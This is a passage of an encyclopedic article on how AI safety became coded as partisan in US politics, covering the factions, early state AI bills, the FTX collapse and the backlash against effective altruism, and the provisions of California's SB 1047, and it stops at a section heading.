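# Partisan coding of AI safety in United States politics

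## What it means for AI safety to belong to a party

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as mass-casualty misuse or the loss of human control over autonomous systems. In 2022, Americans did not associate it with any political party. Over the next four years, fights over state bills, executive orders, government contracts and campaign money led them to associate it with particular factions and then, unevenly, with the Democratic Party.

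Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a position as belonging to one party or faction, whatever its content. For example, once people see a rule requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans as a Democratic idea, supporting it does a Republican legislator some political harm and opposing it may help, for reasons that have little to do with safety plans.

### Four things that can move separately

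An issue can become partisan in at least four ways: politicians change what they say, legislators change how they vote, donors change whom they fund, and voters change what they think. Any of these can happen without the others.

Of the signs that an issue belongs to a party, speech changes fastest and is the easiest to read too much into. In 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, ordered a one-year pause on data centers, and a White House official replied that Democrats wanted to stifle innovation and weaken the country against China. But Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) also described activists with roots in the conservative Tea Party movement protesting against data centers and telling Republicans to stop ignoring them. Data centers are a separate issue from AI safety, but the official's reply would have been a poor guide to how united the right was.

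Roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted, are stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Legislative leaders choose which bills reach the floor, so a party can kill a proposal without a floor vote, and a lopsided vote sometimes means only that the bill required little. Votes can also differ from public opinion. *Issue Ownership and Representation* presents evidence that politicians exploit the public's trust in their party on an issue to enact policy that does not respond to changes in public opinion.

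Donors may deliberately back both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that two rival networks of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates) fought over AI in 2026, and that each had one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Donors' involvement can also weaken a party's influence on its own voters. In three survey experiments, Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found that people followed their party's endorsement significantly less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind it.

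Voters follow politicians on some subjects and ignore them on others. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) traced much of American conservatives' doubt about climate change to political leaders' rhetoric, but found no such link for their doubts about evolution.

### Party cues and issue ownership

Politicians usually influence voters' views through party cues, signals such as a president's endorsement that tell people which side their party is on. In the four studies in Cohen's *Party Over Policy*, participants' attitudes to a social policy depended almost exclusively on their own party's position. The content of the policy mattered much less, and participants denied that their party had influenced them. Cohen studied small groups of strongly partisan students, so the effect may be weaker in the general public. More recent work by Ryan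 McKay and a colleague, summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, found that clear information about a policy makes people less likely to follow the cue, while urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cues from the opposing party can also push voters away from a position. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Democratic leaders provoked a backlash among Republican voters that increased scepticism about climate science.

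The Common Core, a set of school standards for reading and mathematics, is a clear example. Most states adopted it, at first without much controversy. Between 2013 and 2014, according to Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core*, Republican support fell from 57 to 43 percent, while Democratic support barely moved, from 64 to 63. Bobby Jindal, the Republican governor of Louisiana, championed the standards and later sued over them. In 2015, when pollsters in Louisiana described the standards without naming them, 72 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans approved. When they added the words "Common Core" to the same description, support was 57 percent among Democrats and 22 percent among Republicans. Democrats had earlier reacted in much the same way to No Child Left Behind, an education law they had come to associate with George W. Bush.

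Jindal's bills to pull Louisiana out of the Common Core failed, largely because the business lobby opposed him, and a court dismissed his lawsuit. This matters for AI because the policy was still in force at that point, even though its name had become thoroughly partisan.

Issue ownership, a party's standing reputation for handling a subject well, is slower and broader than a cue. Americans consistently name Republicans as the better party on national security and crime, and Democrats on education and the environment. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that neither party performs better or offers more popular policies on the issues it owns, but each gives them priority when in power. Still, *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* argues, based on elections between 1960 and 1992, that voters support candidates whose party has a reputation for competence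 on the issues that concern them.

An issue can pick up party cues long before any party owns it, and AI was in roughly that position in March 2026. Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* cites an NBC News poll from that month which found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI. The Republican pollster who ran the poll called the issue "up for grabs".

### The factions and what they want

Party labels fit AI politics badly because the people who argue about AI formed factions before the parties had positions. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes AI as a rare issue on which politicians and voters are still making up their minds. As late as August 2026, Axios warned readers not to expect clean Republican and Democratic platforms on AI before the midterm elections.

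Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that the companies building the most capable systems need binding rules now. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) counts among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who used to work at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Much of their early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Advocates disagree about how far to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to shut development down, while another wing works with or inside Anthropic, an AI company that has funded much of the political campaign for safety rules and has a commercial interest in their content. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, reports that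 this faction wants the issue to belong to both parties. If so, partisan coding hurts its cause whichever party takes up the issue.

Accelerationists see more danger in delay. They say AI will advance medicine, raise productivity and living standards, and take over dangerous work, so a rule that slows it down would deprive people of those benefits. Investors and founders on the "tech right" also argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States, that it entrenches dominant firms, and that one federal law should replace separate state laws (preemption). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that past waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of extinction are overblown. Texas Public Radio names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as a representative of this view who still has influence in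 the Trump administration.

AI ethics critics focus on the harms that AI already causes, including biased hiring and facial recognition software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers, the environmental damage from data centers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some of them think that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from these harms and lets the companies escape accountability for them. The best known of these critics is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models. These critics often favor regulation, but they compete with safety advocates for legislators' time.

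AI populists start from concerns about power. Those on the left object more to the wealth and political influence of the people who control AI than to the technology itself, and they have applied pressure mainly through the campaign to halt new data centers. On the right, figures such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the Missouri senator Josh Hawley fear for jobs, children, religious values and local communities. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes the resulting quarrel inside Trump's movement as one between secular techno-libertarians and religious paleo-conservatives. In September 2026 Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, were on the same conference program in Washington, and both called for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause until scientists had set safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence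 and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off completely from American AI.

These groups use the same words for different concerns, which makes partisan coding easier. Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of her guide, that "safety" means extinction risk to safety advocates, bias and discrimination to ethics critics, and child safety to Trump's populist supporters. The tech right hears it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the companies they govern. A politician who attacks or praises "AI safety" may therefore mean any of these four things, and a listener may understand a different one.

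### The bipartisan years, 2017 to 2022

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI policy drew fairly little attention in Washington, and members of both parties worked on it together. The House formed an AI Caucus in 2017, and the Senate formed one in 2019. Between 2019 and 2022, state legislators introduced nearly 150 bills on AI, some with solid bipartisan support in red, blue and purple states.

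Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how that worked at the state level in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. They call the rate typical and the sample fairly representative, but it leaned Republican (65 percent, against 54 percent of all legislators), and no one from California, Texas or four other states took part. Only a third of the respondents, about 43 people, were Democrats, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the parties, though not a very large one, where it found no significant difference.

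Democrats and Republicans had similar concerns about AI but disagreed about what the government should do. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference by party, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise. The answers also reflected older partisan disputes. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits; on self-driving cars, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of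 AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in 2022 and 2023, with a wider party gap on policy than on AI's expected effects.

Jacobson and colleagues reviewed the hearings, testimony and votes behind five laws, grouped into four cases, to see how legislators behaved when considering actual bills.

| Law | Main provision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Public access to the workings of tools that score defendants' risk before trial | Unanimous |
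| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity from employers that rely on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person | A small block of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Self-testing and self-reporting by insurers, to prevent discrimination in pricing | Party line |
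| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools, with interim rules | Bipartisan, Republicans divided |

The paper uses these cases to identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can determine whether party loyalties are activated. One is how the problem is defined. Idaho's bill at first required proof that the tools were free of bias, and its supporters talked about race. Opponents called the bias speculative, and the bill barely got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see inside a "black box". The legislature passed that version unanimously.

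The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan disagreement. In Illinois, everyone supported a requirement to notify applicants. Two years later, a requirement to report applicants' race and ethnicity lost the support of some Republicans, who saw it as a burden on small businesses even though it carried no penalty.

Two Colorado bills show the effect of who testifies. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and the opposition was limited to a trade association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Even a representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause. Some Republicans who had fought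 the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was much stricter. This suggests that strict rules alone do not divide the parties, and that organized business opposition may matter more. Businesses can also support regulation, as in Idaho, where the scoring tools threatened bail insurers and their trade group helped draft the bill.

The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem that handles a bill, meaning the established interest groups, officials and arguments in a field such as policing or insurance. A new subject has no subsystem of its own, so its sponsors can choose one. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or pursuing a goal in whichever existing field has the most favorable politics. Idaho's sponsors presented their bill as being about government use of technology instead of criminal justice. Colorado's sponsors combined schools with policing,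 and so largely avoided the usual dispute about crime.

The paper suggests that the period ended partly because some of the agreement had always been a "pseudo-consensus." Republicans could accept a notice requirement as a light burden that tacitly approved the technology, and Democrats could accept it as a first step, but this agreement lasted only until someone proposed a further step. Meanwhile, AI became tied to subjects on which the parties had fixed positions, developers learned to coordinate their lobbying, and the vague "unknown risks" that had made legislators defer to academics grew more concrete. This account is plausible, but the paper's data end in 2022. For later years it relies on other people's surveys and on federal events, such as the renaming of the government's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Vice President JD Vance's statement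 at a 2025 summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The cases also leave out frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and none of the survey questions dealt with loss of control. Applying the triggers to safety policy is therefore an inference, and it suggests reasons for both bipartisan support and partisan division. An AI catastrophe is a novel problem with no obvious tie to race or crime, and prominent academics warn of it. In the states, both features helped bills win votes from each party. But safety advocates want binding duties on developers, and the developers of 2026 are rich and well-organized lobbyists, unlike Clearview AI in 2022.

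### Blocking a policy and undoing one

Two questions apply to each episode after 2022. Did party division block or weaken a policy? And did it undo one that already existed?

The study of the states cannot show whether party division has stopped bills from passing, because Jacobson and colleagues looked only at laws that passed. Even if they had included failed bills, the question would be hard to answer. A bill that fails on a party-line vote may have been going to fail anyway, because industry opposed it or a governor of the sponsor's own party disliked it. A persuasive answer would need evidence that people acted for partisan reasons, such as legislators changing their positions after a cue from their leaders, or sponsors cutting a provision to keep the other party's votes.

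The second question depends partly on legal form. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, without anyone else's approval. A party has to assemble a new majority to repeal a statute, and political scientists have studied how often and when that happens. A policy can also lose force without being canceled or repealed if the officials in charge stop applying it or give the responsible agency another purpose.

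## The collapse of FTX and the reaction against effective altruism

People linked AI safety to effective altruism before they linked it to a political party. The movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, soon faced fraud charges after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Over the following year, academics, journalists, investors and members of Congress attacked the movement's influence on AI policy, for different and sometimes opposite reasons.

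### How effective altruism came to pay for AI safety

Effective altruism began around 2010 among philosophers and donors, many of them in Oxford, who mostly wanted to know which charities saved the most lives per dollar. Some of them came to think that the same reasoning favored work to prevent human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later, so even a small reduction in its probability looked very valuable. Because few other donors funded such work, an extra dollar would also go further. They gave high priority to advanced AI and engineered pandemics for both reasons. The argument depends on how much weight future people deserve and on probabilities that nobody can measure, and effective altruists disagree about both.

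The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It also gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Moskovitz personally joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic that year.

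Bankman-Fried took up effective altruism as a student and went into finance so he could give his earnings away. In February 2022 his exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and related causes. He also invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2024) listed that investment among his purchases with FTX customers' money.

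### The political money of 2022

Bankman-Fried's most visible political vehicle was Protect Our Future, a super PAC formed in January 2022 with a stated purpose unrelated to AI. *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a FactCheck.org profile, gives its aim as electing "champions for pandemic prevention" and notes that it was spending only in Democratic primaries for House seats. The PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) to the Federal Election Commission shows that Bankman-Fried had given it $27 million by June 13, out of $28.2 million received by the end of that month. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that it had spent $24.2 million for and against candidates by mid-August, and all the candidates listed were Democrats.

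Close to half of that went into one primary, in Oregon's new 6th Congressional District. The PAC spent $10.45 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate, and $936,000 opposing his main rival, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022) noted that Flynn had worked on AI and disaster relief, but he campaigned on preventing pandemics. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that by late April no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending.

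The money became an issue in the race. In Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* (2022), a rival Democrat's campaign manager accused "a tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas" of trying to buy the seat for a friend. Flynn's manager replied that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met or spoken. Justice Unites Us, a super PAC created to support Asian Americans in politics, spent a further $846,000 supporting Flynn, who is white. It did not have to disclose until after the primary that the money came from Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022). Flynn lost heavily to Salinas. So the first large attempt to elect someone from the effective altruism movement failed while Bankman-Fried was still rich and respected, and Democrats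 were the first to attack his money.

Bankman-Fried also gave to Republicans, but he hid it. He reported $39.9 million in contributions under his own name for 2021 and 2022, including the $27 million for Protect Our Future, according to Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023). Prosecutors said the whole operation gave more than $100 million to politicians and committees of both parties. Two FTX executives acted as straw donors, giving company money in their own names. Nishad Singh gave to the left. Fortune (2023) quoted an indictment in which a political consultant told the donor later identified as Singh that he was "the center-left face of our spending". Ryan Salame gave $23 million, mostly to Republicans, according to a figure from the campaign finance group OpenSecrets cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. More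 than 300 of the contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, were illegal.

Salame explained the concealment in a private message that prosecutors reproduced in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). He wrote that donating to a Democrat meant no Republican would speak to you, and vice versa. He also said the money was meant to replace opponents of cryptocurrency in both parties with supporters. The prosecutors added that while Bankman-Fried and other colleagues "purported to follow" effective altruism, Salame simply wanted money and influence.

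A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, but he never stood trial on the campaign finance charge, because the Bahamas said it had not extradited him for it. His lawyers argued at sentencing that the government had failed to prove the scheme. But Singh and Salame both pleaded guilty to it, and a judge sentenced Salame to 90 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*.

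This division of labor affected how the public later saw the movement. Donations made in effective altruism's name went openly to Democrats, while most of the Republican money went through a man with no attachment to the movement and was meant to influence crypto policy. Even the pandemic money made effective altruists suspicious. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, written by one of them, investigated whether the PAC had served Bankman-Fried's business interests.

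### The first reaction, on the right and on the left

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Conservative outlets quickly used the story against Democrats. Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* named the candidates Protect Our Future had supported, and in December The Washington Times (2022) compared Bankman-Fried with George Soros, the financier conservatives most often name as the patron of the left. FTX's new managers kept the subject in the news by asking politicians to return the money. Willamette Week's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm FTX Wants Political Contributions Back* (2023) reported that recipients could not avoid repayment by donating the sum to charity. But these stories concerned Democrats and crypto money, and did little to connect either party with AI.

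In October 2023, critics who were mostly on the left connected effective altruism with AI policy. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Each of the three main partners on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. They were the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing with Josh Hawley that companies should need a government license to develop advanced AI, also had such a fellow. Open Philanthropy had also granted $15.5 million that spring to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises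 the government, for work on AI and biological risks.

The critics in the article included Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, objected to the fellowships on ethical grounds. TYT (2023), a left-wing online show, covered the story the day it appeared and described the network as "billionaire-backed". Four days later, Fortune (2023) said in its AI newsletter that the organization was covertly wielding influence across Washington. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the same story, adding only a description of the funder as "left-wing". The story gave readers on both sides reasons for distrust, only some of them partisan.

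### The critics' case and the replies

The complaint about disclosure was the best documented. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Skaggs asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Politico also obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a proposal for licensing AI developers that he had already shown to about 40 congressional staffers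 of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program pursued no particular policy, did not direct fellows to particular offices and included people with varied views on AI risk. The 2022 document had also promised ideological diversity. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted secrecy because his draft was unfinished. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organizations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few technical experts of its own. "Covert" was too strong, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Still, someone reading about a senator's AI bill would not have known that a donor with strong views on AI was paying one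 of the senator's advisers.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were more worried about whose priorities the money served. They shared the ethics critics' fear that talk of extinction would distract from present harms, and Venkatasubramanian doubted that legislators would return to AI after passing one law. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, so one donor's priorities could reach legislators through several experts who seemed independent of one another. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could study both catastrophic and everyday harms. CSET said that it chose its own research and recommendations, and Open Philanthropy said that it funded many people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. The fear of distraction was reasonable but unproven, since neither side pointed to a bill on present harms that had failed because Congress was busy with future harms.

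The charge with the most money at stake was that safety rules would favor large firms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to require licenses, and Raji argued that only a few companies would be able to comply. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to Anthropic, a likely beneficiary. Its head of AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment in it back into philanthropy. Levine also wrote that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems were less dangerous. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly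 opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners".

A high enough threshold does spare small companies, as Levine said, but a license can still keep out a start-up that wants to build its own frontier model. A duty to publish safety plans is much less of a barrier, so the critics had a stronger case against the licensing schemes of 2023 than they would have had against lighter rules.

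### The accelerationists and the OpenAI board

Three days after Politico's article, Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He restated the accelerationists' case against delay in moral terms, writing that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. His main historical example was nuclear power, which he thought excessive caution had stifled, causing enormous harm. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he said had demoralized society, along with sustainability, tech ethics and "trust and safety". This grouped effective altruists with the left-wing academics who had just been attacking them.

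Andreessen had made a more specific argument that June, in an essay that divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit when rules shut out their competitors. The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups wanted the sale of alcohol banned. His argument resembled Raji's complaint, although she wanted more regulation of AI and he wanted less. Some of his allies called themselves "effective accelerationists", a play on effective altruism, and the manifesto listed two pseudonymous promoters of the slogan among its "patron saints". It also described techno-optimism as compatible with left-wing and right-wing politics. Andreessen stood to gain from his argument because his firm invests in AI companies. In 2023, though, he was attacking a rival faction within the technology industry more than a political party.

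That quarrel reached a much larger audience on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner of CSET and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly wrecked the leading AI company because they feared its products. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI and a donor to Democrats, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. By then,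 the view that effective altruism was to blame was widely accepted in Silicon Valley.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), urging care in how the agency funded outside research. NIST was then setting up the new AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order. Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, including the committee's chairman, Republican Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

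The lawmakers' letter did not name the organizations that worried them. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told Politico that one was RAND (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND was already under scrutiny for helping to shape the Biden order, and DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) also connected that role with RAND's ties to effective altruism.

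The letter was bipartisan, and it was the closest that the reaction of 2023 came to affecting policy. The signers questioned the quality of AI safety research and how NIST might fund it, but they did not ask NIST to abandon the institute. One of them, the Democrat Valerie Foushee, signed even though Protect Our Future had spent about $1 million supporting her in her 2022 primary. Two months later Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024). The response argued that claims about AI safety methods lacked scientific validity and that NIST should develop better methods that protected people's rights.

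Politico continued the series in 2024 with reports on new safety groups lobbying Congress and on the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given the nonprofit cryptocurrency worth about $660 million. Conservative outlets increasingly covered the same network. The Washington Examiner repeated Stretton's objection to the Horizon fellowships, along with Horizon's reply, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. David Sacks later used the association with effective altruism against Anthropic.

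### Bankman-Fried in a 2025 advertisement

Three years after FTX failed, a super PAC invoked Bankman-Fried in an attack on a state legislator over AI regulation. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models, and was running for Congress. The super PAC, Leading the Future, whose early backers included Andreessen and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, attacked him in one of its first two television advertisements. The group argued that his bill would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", crush innovation and lead to job losses in New York without keeping people safe. It also claimed that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried".

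Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called this last claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. Those facts show that Bores's donors belonged to a movement Bankman-Fried once financed, but not that a group he funded was backing Bores, which is how viewers would have understood the claim. Popular Information's correction is brief and does not examine each of Bores's supporters, but the burden of proof lay with the people making the accusation.

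A congressional candidate in New York City has to win over Democratic voters, and those voters would not welcome a candidate's ties to a crypto billionaire convicted of fraud, whichever party he had donated to. The advertisement relied on the kind of distrust of donors that Robison had measured, and made a Democratic position on AI look like a rich man's project. In 2025, the effective altruist label was still useful for attacks within a party as well as between parties.

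### What FTX itself caused

When FTX collapsed, AI safety lost its second-largest source of expected money, and opponents could link the field to a well-known criminal, Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse also made ordinary questions about effective altruism's influence seem more sinister. In 2023, Politico described effective altruism as a movement made famous by the "disgraced" founder of FTX, although the money it was investigating came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

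Most of the conflict would probably have happened even without FTX's collapse. AI ethics researchers had been arguing with safety advocates about priorities for years, and Open Philanthropy's grants would have attracted reporters as soon as Congress took up AI. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and gave companies and investors far more to lose from regulation, which is enough to explain Andreessen's opposition. The dispute at OpenAI was about Altman's conduct. The critics of 2023 would still have had their arguments about disclosure, priorities and competition, although they would have lacked their strongest insult.

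FTX also explains little of the later division between the parties. Its open giving to Democrats let conservatives describe effective altruism as left-wing. But a year after the bankruptcy, Republican senators were still employing Horizon fellows, Hawley was still working on licensing with a Democrat, and members of both parties signed the letter to NIST. The collapse may have delayed partisan coding. In May 2022, Bankman-Fried had talked of spending between $100 million and $1 billion on the 2024 election. If he had stayed rich and kept giving as he had through Protect Our Future, a donor known for his fear of AI would have been among the largest funders of Democratic candidates just as Congress began to write AI laws.

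## California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to putting binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7. Both chambers passed it at the end of August, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on September 29. Democrats also supplied nearly all of the votes for the bill and led much of the opposition to it, although people often say that it polarized AI safety.

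### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so salaries did not count and owning cheaper chips did not lower the estimate. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In 2024, no model on the market was publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations.

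SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them. Another clause came close to describing loss of control. It covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not cover biased hiring software or ordinary deepfakes.

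Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a version with trade secrets and sensitive details removed, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

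Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior officer and report any safety incident to that office within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

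The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer still controlled. This mattered to companies such as Meta, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) and cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. But the duty of reasonable care extended to many copies outside the developer's control, including ones that other people had altered. The bill therefore increased the legal risk of publishing a very powerful open model, but it did not ban open models, contrary to what some opponents claimed.

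Only the attorney general could sue over these safety duties. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of companies building similarly powerful models.

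### Just above and just below the threshold

Four imaginary companies show how the two tests worked together.

| Company | Computing operations | Market cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains a new model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $105 million | Yes |
| B trains a new model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $95 million | No, too cheap |
| C trains a new model | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | $105 million | No, too little computing |
| D fine-tunes A's model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $12 million | Yes, and D becomes its developer |

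All the duties described above would have applied to Company A. If it had violated one and harm had followed, it could have been fined up to $10.5 million, or up to $31.5 million for a later violation, in addition to any damages. The duties would not have applied to Company B, though its model was equally large, or to a start-up that spent $1 million adapting Company A's model to read medical records.

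The cost test would have grown more lenient as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the number of operations, but the $100 million figure could have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing had halved, repeating A's training run would have produced an equally capable model for about $52 million, and the law would not have covered it.

### Ten rounds of amendments

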